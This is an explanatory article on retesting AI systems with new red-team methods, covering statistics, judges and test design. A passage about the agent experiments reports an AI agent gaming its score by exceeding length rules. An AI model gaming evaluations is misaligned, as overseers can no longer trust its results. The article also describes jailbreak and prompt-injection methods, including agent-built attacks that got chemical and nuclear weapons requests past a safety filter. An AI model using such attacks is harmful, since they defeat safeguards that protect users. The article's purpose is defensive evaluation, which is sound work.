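# Retesting AI Systems with New Red-Team Methods

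## What retesting with a new method means

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. AI developers have widely adopted it, and each exercise shows what one set of attacks achieved against one system at one time. Retesting means attacking a system that has already been red-teamed, using a method its earlier testers did not try.

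Suppose an insurance company puts a chatbot on its website to help customers file claims, and configures it to refuse any help with faking one. In January a red team sends it 400 single-message requests for such help, each under some pretext, and the chatbot refuses them all. The company keeps the same model, filters and settings. In June the team returns with a program that holds whole conversations, opening with innocent questions and choosing each message based on the last reply. In nine of 50 conversations, the chatbot explains how to fake a claim. Because the company changed nothing between the tests, the chatbot must already have had this weakness in January.

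### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red team" comes from war games, though accounts differ on which ones. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) traces the colour to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American exercises, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s. Computer security then borrowed the idea. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency had red teams assess classified systems in the 1980s, and organisations later hired "tiger teams" for much the same work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested extending the practice to AI, and Microsoft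 formally set up an AI red team that year. Still, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-team exercise until then.

One military programme comes close to routine retesting. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, judged the Defense Department's record with red teams "mixed at best" but counted a Navy programme among the successes. The Navy started it in the early 1970s to look for weaknesses in American missile submarines that the Soviet Union might exploit. The programme was still running three decades later, when its analysts had moved on to terrorist threats and security in port.

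A red team, unlike a real attacker, has permission to attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized" to emulate an adversary. In AI, the team may consist of people, programs, or people running programs.

### The vocabulary of a test

An attack is one particular attempt, and an attack method is a general way of producing attacks. The 400 January messages were separate attacks that used the same method, which was to ask in a single message under a pretext. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's red team, similarly distinguishes a technique from a procedure, meaning the steps needed to reproduce an attack. The January attacks were also static, meaning that the team fixed them in advance and sent them regardless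 of the chatbot's replies. The June attacks were adaptive, because the program adjusted them in response to the chatbot's replies.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one against a model that takes images and text. The model usually refused requests for illegal content in the text box, but often complied when testers overlaid similar instructions on an image. A team that had tested only the text box would have reported that the model was fairly resistant to jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks work on a single request, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, with each study setting its own threshold for "most".

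In a prompt injection the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and those instructions turn the model against its user's purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction, the assistant follows it and shows its user a malicious link, and the user clicks. Here the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. (Usage varies. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, also counts injections that the user types in, and calls the hidden kind "indirect".)

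Safeguards are measures a developer uses to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns. The insurer might have a filter that blocks any message mentioning forged receipts. Developers increasingly combine safeguards so that the others can still work if one fails, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. As a result, an attack that works when a tester tries it on the model alone may never reach the model in the finished product.

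Before testing, a team has to decide whom to imitate. A threat model states the assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. For the insurer, the attacker might be a customer with an ordinary account, no inside knowledge and a free weekend. A disgruntled employee who can read the filter's rules would require a different threat model and a different test. Microsoft's scheme also allows the attacker to be an ordinary user who triggers a failure by accident.

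The budget limits the queries, computing, money and expert time a test may use. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time when attackers get ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the success rate per attempt would be about 7%. Real attempts are seldom independent, so the 7% is only a rough guide, but either figure is of little use to a reader without the number of attempts.

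A judge, which may be a person, a panel or another model, must also decide whether an attempt succeeded. Suppose the chatbot refuses to help with a fake claim but then, as a warning, lists the mistakes that give fakers away. One judge would call that a refusal and another a success. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models judge well enough on simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliably in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, where the team used human specialists.

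The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of confirmed successes divided by the number of attempts, for a stated attack, system and judge. The insurer's chatbot had an ASR of 0/400, or 0%, in January and 9/50, or 18%, in June. These two rates are not fully comparable, because an attempt was one message in January and a whole conversation in June.

### The definition, and what it leaves out

A retest is a test of an already tested system with an attack method that its testers had not used on it before.

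"System" here means everything under attack, including the safeguards and settings around the model. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red teaming for focusing on models and neglecting the larger systems they sit in. Defining the system as the model alone would repeat that mistake, because the safeguards or settings can change while the model stays the same. Ideally, the owner keeps a snapshot, a preserved and identifiable version of the whole system, to prevent later disputes about whether it changed.

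A method counts as new if it has not been tried on the system before, even if it has been used elsewhere. If the June team had used a technique published two years earlier that the January team had skipped for lack of time, the June test would still have been a retest. It would also have been a retest whether it found nine holes or none.

Sorting tests by whether the system and the method are old or new gives four kinds.

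| | Old method (already used on this system or its predecessor) | New method (not used on either) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** (unchanged since its last test) | Repeat of an earlier test | Retest |
| **New system** (changed, or a new version) | Regression test | First test of a new version with new methods |

A repeat is a check on whether the earlier result holds up. Repeats are more useful for generative models than for ordinary software because a generative model can answer the same input differently each time. When Microsoft's team examined an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times. If the insurer's team had sent its 400 messages again in February and got two successes, chance alone could have explained the change.

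A regression test reruns known attacks on a changed system to see whether old weaknesses have returned. The idea comes from software engineering, where CWDS's *Regression Test*, a California government glossary entry, lists bug fixes, enhancements, new configurations and swapped electronic components as changes that call for one. The international standard reproduced in imbus' *regression testing* entry adds changes to the software's environment. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2019), from the body that certifies software testers, files regression testing under "change-related testing", which begins when someone modifies the system. A retest with a new method doesn't depend on such a change. In the insurer's case nobody had modified anything, so a company that tested only after modifications would not have run the June test.

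The bottom right-hand cell covers a developer testing this year's model with this year's attacks. Such a test can find serious weaknesses, but it cannot by itself show whether the previous version had them too.

A team may also check that a repair works. Say the insurer adds a filter in July to catch the June conversations, and the team reruns the nine that succeeded. The system has changed and the method is old, so this check belongs in the same cell as the regression test. It is narrower, because it covers only the fault that someone has just tried to fix, while a regression test looks for old faults coming back anywhere. Software testers call this check confirmation testing and, confusingly, also "retesting". imbus' *The software testing technical terms* defines it as rerunning cases that previously failed, to evaluate the corrective action. A company that had only confirmed its own repairs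 could truthfully report that it had retested everything, so anyone reading "we retested the system" in a security report should find out which sense the writer meant.

Some programmes deliberately combine these kinds of test. Microsoft ran break-fix cycles to make its Phi-3 language models safer, alternating red teaming with repair. Each repair creates a new version of the system, so the old attacks serve as repair checks and regression tests, and any new method counts as a first test of that version.

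### Three borderline cases

If the insurer's team goes back to its single-message pretexts with a hundred times the budget, sending 40,000 instead of 400, the test is by definition a repeat. If one such message in a thousand succeeds, 400 independent messages had about a 67% chance of finding nothing, while 40,000 should produce around forty successes. The company would find those as unwelcome as the June result, but the distinction still matters because the two findings imply different attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the practical goal of security as raising the cost of an attack, ideally well beyond what the attacker stands to gain. A hundredfold budget represents a richer attacker, and so a different threat model, whereas a new method may succeed for the same customer with the same free weekend. If the extra money pays for a different way of working, such as a program that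 learns from each refusal, the method has changed and the test is a retest.

An old method driven by a stronger attacker model is harder to classify. Many methods now use one language model to write attacks on another. Microsoft's open-source toolkit PyRIT can do this with uncensored versions of powerful models such as GPT-4, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the toolkit benefits as such models improve. Suppose the insurer's team keeps its June program and replaces only the model that writes the messages. "Repeat with a stronger attacker" is a fair description unless the successes come from an approach that appears nowhere in the June transcripts, which a capable enough model may find. In that case, the team has in effect tried a new method. The team may therefore need to read the conversations afterwards to choose the right label, which is probably unavoidable when attacker models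 partly write their own plans.

The case where the model stays the same but its filter changes is easier to classify. The filter is part of the system, so changing it makes a new system, and a test of the whole product is not a retest. It is a regression test if it uses the old attacks and a first test of a new version if it uses new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that applications built on the same model can be open to very different attacks. But the classification depends on what the testers set out to attack, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* recommends that they first settle which artifact they are evaluating. If the January team had bypassed the filter and tested the model directly, and the June team did the same with a new method, the June test would be a retest of the model, even if the company had changed the filter in between.

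## What a passed test shows, and why a new method can overturn it

In January the insurer's chatbot refused all 400 requests for help with a fake claim. The test shows that the chatbot, with the model, filters and settings it then had, gave no help that the judge recognised when a team with an ordinary customer's account sent it 400 single messages using prepared pretexts. This is narrower than the conclusion the company might well have drawn, that the chatbot does not help people fake claims. A statement of the result has to specify the system, attacks, budget, level of access, goals and judge, because leaving any of them out would claim more than the evidence supports. For example, the team asked only about faking claims, so the company learned nothing about whether the chatbot would reveal another customer's file.

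Testers need to state how much access the attacker had, because access determines how much an attacker can learn from a failed attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. An attacker with the least access, like the insurer's team, sees only the text of the reply. One with more access also sees the probabilities the model gave to the possible outputs. One with full, or white-box, access can inspect the model's parameters and calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output.

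The result also depends on the judge, and even a good judge can miss successful attacks. The research organisation FAR.AI uses three automated evaluators together to decide whether a jailbreak has worked. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared the evaluators' verdicts with human labels on 600 replies. The evaluators wrongly counted as successes 2.3% of the replies that people had labelled as failures, but they missed 23.6% of the real successes. A judge with that miss rate would have had almost a one-in-four chance of missing a single real success among the insurer's 400 attempts.

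### The best attack so far is a lower bound

For a fixed system, set of goals and judge, each attack has a true success rate, which is the share of attempts that would succeed if the team could repeat the attack forever. The worst case is the highest of these rates over every attack the threat model allows, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. A team can only know about the attacks it has tried. Because those are a subset of the allowed attacks, the highest rate among them is a lower bound on the worst case.

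Trying more attacks can raise this bound but never lower it. Suppose the January pretexts have a true rate of 0.1% and the June conversations 18%. The June test raises the best rate so far from 0.1% to 18%. If the team then tries a third method that works 5% of the time, the best rate stays at 18%. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point about ordinary software in 1970. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) quotes his remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never be used "to show their absence".

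The argument depends on the team keeping the chatbot, the judge and the threat model fixed. If the insurer repairs the chatbot, the worst case may fall, and the old bound applies only to the earlier version. If the team switches to a stricter judge, some earlier successes may no longer count. An attack from outside the threat model, such as one by an employee who can read the filter's rules, raises the bound for such employees but not for customers.

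A reported attack success rate of 0% for the chatbot is therefore easy to misread. It means that none of the attacks in the test succeeded. It is only a lower bound on the worst-case rate, which could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Sampling error is a separate problem

The lower-bound argument is about true rates, which nobody observes. Teams estimate them from a limited number of attempts, so a measured rate can be above or below the true one. Picking the highest of many measured rates makes an overestimate more likely. Suppose a team tries 100 attacks 20 times each, and each has a true success rate of 5%. There is about an 80% chance that at least one attack succeeds four or more times, so the team would probably report a best rate of 20% or higher, even though the true rate is 5%.

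The remedy is to run the winners again on fresh attempts. Timm and colleagues do this in stages. They try each candidate jailbreak on eight harmful requests in a given domain, such as chemical weapons, and keep it if it works on at least half. They then try the remaining jailbreaks on 24 different requests, and run those that again work on at least half on the full set of 72. A jailbreak must work on at least 75% of the full set to count as universal. More attempts of this kind reduce sampling error, but they give no information about attacks the team never tried.

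When an attack never succeeds in testing, the measured rate is 0%, but the true rate may be slightly higher. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because any larger value would make a run with no successes even less likely. Solving for p gives roughly −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The upper bound is about 1% for no successes in 300 attempts and 0.75% for the insurer's 0 in 400.

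The 18% rate measured five months later does not contradict the January result. The rule covers only further attempts drawn in the same way as the first 400, which here means single messages written by the same team under the same sorts of pretext. The January sampling could not include whole conversations, so the 0.75% bound never applied to them.

The attempts also have to be independent, and in red teaming they often aren't. For example, the team may have written 20 pretexts and worded each in 20 ways. If the chatbot reacts almost only to the pretext, the team has in effect made 20 attempts, and the upper bound is about 14%.

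### A toy model

A long test carried out in good faith can still miss many of a system's weaknesses. Suppose a system has ten. Each week, method A has a 0.3 probability of finding each of six weaknesses and a 0.001 probability of finding each of the other four. Method B has a 0.3 probability each week of finding each of those four and, for simplicity, never finds the other six. The table gives the average number of new weaknesses found.

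| | The six that A finds easily | The four that A hardly ever finds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, weeks 1 to 10 | 5.83 | 0.04 | 5.87 |
| Method A, weeks 11 to 20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Method B, one week | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The chance that A misses an easy weakness ten weeks running is 0.7^10, or just under 3%, so after ten weeks the team has found nearly all six. In about four cases out of five, the next ten weeks turn up nothing new. Anyone reading the team's log would reasonably think the testing was finished. One week of B then finds 1.2 new weaknesses on average. Method A would take about 356 weeks, or nearly seven years, to find as many of the four.

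I chose those numbers to make the point, of course, and other numbers would unmake it.

If A had a 0.3 probability of finding each of the ten weaknesses in any given week, fewer than 0.3 weaknesses would remain undiscovered on average after ten weeks, and B would find almost nothing new. The case for a new method depends on the old one having a blind spot, and we can't tell from the old method's log whether it has one.

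The flattening is common in practice. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, on a widely used library for decoding images. After one day, the fuzzer had covered an estimated 98% of the code paths it could reach given unlimited time, and after seven days it had covered 99.7%. The estimated total of 5,408 paths doesn't include any that only another tool can reach.

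### What a new method can add

The most direct advantage of a new method is that it can adapt to the defence. If the insurer's filter blocks any message that mentions forged receipts, a pretext that mentions them will fail however often the team sends it. An attacker who works out the rule will ask about something else. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences by choosing and tuning attacks for each one.

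A method may also search more, or search with better feedback. An attacker who sees only a refusal learns that the attempt failed, but nothing more. An attacker who can see the model's output probabilities can tell whether a change of wording made compliance more likely, even if the model still refused, and can keep the changes that helped. With full access, the attacker can calculate which changes look promising before trying them. Even then, the search can take many queries. According to Nasr and colleagues, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known white-box method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to tune a string of just 20 tokens, the word fragments that models read. That is 256,000 queries, far more than a customer could make in a weekend.

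Other methods use a part of the input that earlier testers did not test, as Microsoft's red team did by putting its requests in an image. Timm and colleagues list five places where an attacker can put material: the standing instructions, the earlier messages in the conversation, the current message, the results that tools return, and the follow-up messages. They note that models sometimes treat tool results as more authoritative than what the user types. In a longer conversation, an attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless alone, so a filter that reads one message at a time will miss it.

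A new method can be a combination of known techniques. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them for testing. Some carry the harmful request, others add a persona or a false claim of authority, and others disguise the text. The team counted more than 100 million valid combinations. A developer who tests the 67 techniques one by one leaves almost all of these combinations untested. FAR.AI itself ran only 1,500, of which 1,000 were drawn at random and 500 were chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

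The red-teamer's combinations succeeded much more often than the random ones against the models that failed at all. Yet both sets tended to succeed most on the same pairings of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairings. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but did not uncover different ones. In the toy model's terms, the red-teamer was finding the easy six faster, so a higher success rate is not by itself evidence of a new weakness.

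### AI agents that devise attack methods

A stronger attacker model can write more persuasive messages, and it can also design the attack method, as a researcher would. *Claudini* (2026) tests the second possibility. Its agents wrote search programs rather than jailbreaks. These programs look for a short string that pushes a model towards the attacker's chosen output when added to a request. GCG is the best-known program of this kind.

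The researchers gave each agent the code and scores of more than 30 earlier methods, along with a script that ran any new method on a fixed computing budget. The agent read the results, proposed a variant, wrote the code, ran it, looked at the score and began again. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, so developers can use it as a filter. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request. The researchers then tested them on 40 others it had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best earlier method got 47.5% of these past the filter, while the agent's best method got 80% through. A separate run that started from scratch reached 75%.

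In the second experiment, the agent practised making three small models produce random strings of tokens. The researchers then used the resulting methods against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. The best new method succeeded in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method succeeded in 82%, even after an automated tool had tuned its settings.

In both experiments the old and new methods had the same target, goals, judge and computing budget, so the difference in results came from the method. The size of the gain on the filter is a little uncertain, because the researchers reported whichever of a run's roughly 100 versions did best on the 40 test requests, which makes that version look better than it is. But they chose the best of 33 earlier methods in the same way, and the two runs gave similar results.

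The agents were less inventive than their scores might suggest, mostly recombining parts of published methods and adjusting the settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again. They did much worse without the library. Opus 4.6 got the error it was trying to minimise down to 0.12 with the library, but only to 2.12 when it started from GCG alone with internet access. Late in one run, the agent began gaming its score, for instance by making the string longer than the rules allowed. Its training score improved, but the methods did no better on requests it had not seen.

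All these methods need full access to the model, including its parameters, so the developer of a hosted chatbot could run them directly against it but an outsider could not. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least survive this kind of automated attack. That seems reasonable for developers who can give an agent full access, since even attacks that recombined old ideas beat every earlier method in the comparison.

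### Estimating what nobody has found

A team cannot list the weaknesses it has missed, but it may be able to estimate how likely it is to find a new one. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have yet to see. A common tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

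Suppose the insurer's team runs its June program until it has 40 successful conversations, and sorts them by the approach that worked. Four approaches account for 36 of them. The other four conversations each used an approach that appears only once. The estimate is 4/40, so there is about a 10% chance that the next success will use a new approach.

If any one of the 40 successes had come last, it would have been of a new kind only if none of the other 39 was of the same kind, which is true of four of the 40. If the next success comes from the same source as the first 40, it should be of a new kind about one time in ten.

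Forty observations give only a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the method for a different purpose, sets out a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz. With N independent observations, the estimate is within 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N) of the truth with probability at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, this margin is 83 percentage points for 40 observations, which is too wide to be useful, and eight points for 4,000. The guarantee covers every possible distribution, so the error is usually smaller, but 40 observations are still too few to rely heavily on the 10%.

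The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its successes. If it counts each wording as a separate kind, all 40 are unique and the estimate is 100%. If it groups them into two broad kinds of 20 each, the estimate is zero.

Böhme brought these methods to software testing by treating each path through a program as a species and each generated input as a specimen. Twelve hours into the test of the image library, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives an estimated chance of about seven in a million that the next input would reach a new path. No input had crashed the program, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so the same figure was an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. After 24 hours the estimate had dropped to about 0.8 in a million. A tester can use such figures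 to decide whether running the tool longer is worth the money.

In a footnote, Böhme adds that all the statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Suppose the team in the toy model runs method A for 20 weeks and logs every find, including repeats. It will record each of the six easy weaknesses about six times, and probably no weakness will appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate will be about 0.3% on average, which is close to the true chance that A's next find will be new. But method B's first find will almost certainly be new, because B finds only the four weaknesses that A nearly always misses. A low estimate is therefore a good reason to stop using A, but not to stop testing altogether.

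What the estimate means depends on who does the sampling. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that for a fuzzer, how common a bug is reflects only how the tool generates inputs. They apply the same fraction to reports from people trying out software before its release, where it estimates the share of users who will run into an unknown defect. This estimate, which they call a conservative upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, it was at or above the true figure in 53% of samples.

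Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper bound on the chance that an AI system's next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. The bound stays valid even if developers check it after every session and stop as soon as they like the result, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence bound. They tested it on records of coding agents, sorting the failures into 538 kinds. The procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance was below 10%.

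That guarantee applies to ordinary use. It requires test sessions drawn from the same distribution as real use, or from one that differs from it in a known way, and attacks meet neither condition. A weakness that one customer in a million would find by accident barely affects the estimate, but an attacker who has heard about it can use it every time. A red team's findings are also a poor sample, because a good team changes what it tries after each success.

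### Putting a price on an unfound jailbreak

In an appendix to their FAR.AI report, Timm and colleagues express a passed test as an estimate of what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. They assume an attacker who takes candidates from the pool in random order and tries each on eight requests. A candidate that works on at least half of them goes on to a fuller test of 103 requests in all, and the attacker stops at the first candidate to pass. The expected cost is the price of an attempt, times the average number of attempts per candidate, times the number of candidates the attacker goes through before one passes. A further factor corrects for near-identical candidates.

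The number of candidates the attacker goes through is the size of the pool divided by the number in it that should pass. When a test finds no universal jailbreak, as happened with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the divisor is zero and the cost becomes infinite. FAR.AI therefore replaces the zero with −ln(0.05), or about 3, which is the rule of three again. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true share of working ones is probably no more than 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would need to go through at least 333 on average. With FAR.AI's costs, the result is "more than $14,200".

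Timm and colleagues interpret this as 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least" that much if a jailbreak exists. That claim is too strong because the calculation bounds an average. Even if the true share were exactly 3 in 1,000, about 63% of attackers would succeed before spending the average amount, and some would succeed almost at once. The same $14,200 appears for all 12 combinations of model and domain in which the test found nothing, across models from four companies, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any one model.

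The bound also assumes that the attacker draws from FAR.AI's pool. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust an attack by repeatedly querying the target, because running them across so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. An attacker who uses one might pay much more or much less than $14,200.

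## Telling a missed weakness from a new one

In the example, the June test of the insurer's chatbot could prove that the January team had missed a weakness only because the company changed nothing between the tests. Real companies can seldom be sure that nothing changed. When an attack succeeds after an earlier test found nothing, the system may have changed, the testers may have used a different judge or a bigger budget, or one team may have been luckier. The explanation determines whether the company needs better tests or needs to raise the problem with a supplier that introduced the weakness.

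### Changes nobody announced

A company that rents its model from a developer may not know what restrictions are in place or when the developer changes the model or its filters. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, one restriction gave users no sign that it was operating. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company decided to make the restriction visible after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". While the restriction was hidden, a tester who ran into it could have logged a poor answer without knowing the cause.

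Results can also drift between test dates for unidentified reasons. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put this drift at 0 to 10 percentage points in their tests of attacks on models with added defences. A ten-point drift could raise a reported result of 2% to 12% without any new attack method.

A change in one component may also expose an old weakness in another. Zhang and colleagues counted how many refusals came from a text filter and how many from the model behind it. When they disguised harmful requests as code or formal logic, the filter blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44. When they put the requests in an image, the filter blocked none and only the model refused any. If a company's product passes a test because the model refuses such image requests, and the supplier then swaps in a more compliant model, the product has a new weakness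 even though the filter was already missing those requests.

### The same attack under different instructions

A chatbot's standing instructions are part of the system too, and rewording them can change how well an attack works. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three published attack methods on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each of the 21 pairs of model and method, they prepared attacks for 50 harmful requests with the model in its default state. They then sent the same attacks after giving the model one of five personality descriptions, none of which mentioned safety. They turned off random sampling so that ordinary variation between replies would not affect the results.

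In 18 of the 21 pairs, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than the default. The largest rise, from 2% to 58%, came when Llama-2-7B had a conscientious personality. Rates also fell with some personalities. For example, one method's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 54% by default to 2% with an agreeable personality.

The figure of 18 out of 21 is less dramatic than it sounds, because in nine of the 18 pairs the best personality beat the default by only one or two of the 50 requests, or two to four percentage points. Picking the best of five personalities could easily produce gaps that small by chance. The rise to 58% is much too large for that explanation. When the researchers gave the same model 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as "English Tutor" and "Data Analyst", the success rate ranged from 10% to 86%. But on two other sets of harmful requests,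 where they used a simpler judge, the same method had a 0% success rate on that model under the default and all five personalities.

The falls are hard to interpret because Park and colleagues prepared every attack against the default state and did not adjust it afterwards. An attacker who adapted to the agreeable model might do much better than 2%.

If the insurer's marketing department rewrites the chatbot's instructions in April to make it sound friendlier, the June team is testing a different system, and a team that records only the model's name will not notice the change.

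### Judges, set-ups and budgets

Changing the judge can change the result even when the replies are the same. Park and colleagues asked three experts to label 100 replies and compared two automated judges with the majority verdict. GPT-4's labels matched that verdict 92% of the time. A simpler judge, which counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, matched it 62% of the time. Both missed about 13% of the successful attacks, but the simpler judge counted 53% of the failed attacks as successes, compared with about 5% for GPT-4. If one in ten of a chatbot's replies were harmful, these error rates would produce a measured success rate of about 13% with GPT-4 and about 57% with the simpler judge.

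The scoring rule also affects whether a jailbreak counts as a success. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) sent each jailbreak to a model ten times and had a judge score every reply from 0 to 1. They used the average score to measure the jailbreak's strength and the best score to decide whether it had succeeded. A jailbreak that scores 1 once and 0 nine times has an average of 0.1 and a best score of 1. If the threshold for success is 0.5, a team using the average would report a failure, while a team using the best score would report a success from the same ten replies.

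Testers can also connect a defence in a way that no real deployment would. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter on disguised attacks, as a real attacker would send them, and separately on the plain requests behind the disguises, which a real filter would never see. The filter blocked 98 of 100 plain requests, and the attack success rate was 1%, compared with 25% to 48% when the filter received the disguised attacks. If one team tested with the plain requests in January and another with the disguised attacks in June, the defence would seem to have become much weaker, even though only the test had changed. This mistake is easy to make because the code that Zhang and colleagues examined had a single field for the prompt, with no way to distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded.

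A bigger budget can also make an unchanged system look weaker, as the insurer's 40,000 messages would. A stronger attacker model can do the same, and a team may not log it as a change because the method keeps its name.

Unequal testing can also make a newer system look safer. The security vendor 0DIN reported 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. But its testing of Fable 5 stopped early when Anthropic suspended the model, and 0DIN calls 11 a minimum. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the shorter test.

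### How much chance can explain

Language models can reply differently to identical inputs, so a single attempt may be poor evidence of whether an attack works. Angell and colleagues combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, then used random sampling to collect ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. For most prompts, all ten replies got the same score. But for about a quarter, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.75, including nearly one in five prompts where the scores ranged from 0 to 1.

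A tester who tried one of the most variable prompts only once could have recorded either a complete failure or a complete success. If only one reply in ten is harmful, a single attempt will miss the weakness 90% of the time. Some of the variation may come from the judge, which was also a language model, but single attempts would be unreliable either way.

Chance can also produce a small change in the totals, like the two successes in the insurer's imagined February repeat, so a team should run more attempts before looking for a cause.

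### Crossing the methods with the systems

Testers can separate most of these explanations by running the old and new methods on both the preserved snapshot and the current system, with the same goals, budget and judge in all four tests. Suppose a bank has updated its chatbot several times since its first red-team exercise but kept a snapshot of the original. Its team makes 400 attempts in each test and gets these results.

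| | Original snapshot | Current system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old method** | 2% (8 successes) | 1% (4 successes) |
| **New method** | 30% (120 successes) | 12% (48 successes) |

On the snapshot, the new method succeeds 30% of the time and the old one 2%. Everything else is the same, so the 28-point difference comes from the method. The original chatbot already had the weakness, and the first exercise missed it.

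The new method's success rate falls from 30% on the snapshot to 12% on the current system, so the updates reduced the weakness rather than introducing it, whether or not the bank meant them to. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point fall is roughly 12 to 24 points.

The old method's results, 2% and 1%, show no sign that old weaknesses have returned, but they are not good evidence of improvement either. If both versions were equally vulnerable to the old method, the 12 successes would still split at least as unevenly as eight and four about 39% of the time by chance.

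On the current system, the old method succeeds 1% of the time and the new one 12%. A bank that reran only its old attacks would see the 1% rate and could easily conclude that its chatbot was secure.

The new method added 28 points to the bank's figure, and the updates took away 18. Without the crossed design, the bank would probably have only two of the four figures, the 2% from its first exercise and the 12% from its latest. It might then conclude that a recent update had made the chatbot ten points worse. Blaming an update would have been reasonable if the new method had scored 2% on the snapshot and 12% on the current system.

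Even the four averages may not reveal that an update fixed most of the old weakness but introduced a small new one. In that case, some of the 48 successes on the current system could involve requests that failed on the snapshot. The team should compare results request by request and retest any requests that succeeded only on the current system, in case the difference was due to chance.

If the new method is adaptive, the team should let it adapt to the current system and the snapshot separately, with the same budget for each. Attacks tuned to the current system might fail on a snapshot that has the same weakness, which would make an old weakness look new.

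The team should also run all four tests in the same period. Zhang and colleagues first compared their realistic and unrealistic set-ups using results from different days, and found gaps of 33 to 60 points across four pairs of model and attack. When they ran both set-ups in one campaign, the gaps were 23 to 49 points. The effect was real, but testing on different days had probably exaggerated it.

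### When no snapshot survives

If the bank kept no snapshot of the old system, it cannot try the new method on it and has only the 2% from its old report. Running both methods on the current system can show that the new one finds a weakness the old one hardly ever finds, but not how long that weakness has been there. Even if the old method gives about 2% again, an update could have introduced a weakness that only the new method finds.

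The team can rescore old transcripts with its current judge to see whether a change of judge explains the difference. It can also search them for replies in which the old chatbot began to comply before refusing. Dated version names and change notices from the developer may also rule out some updates as the cause, but only if the developer announces every change.

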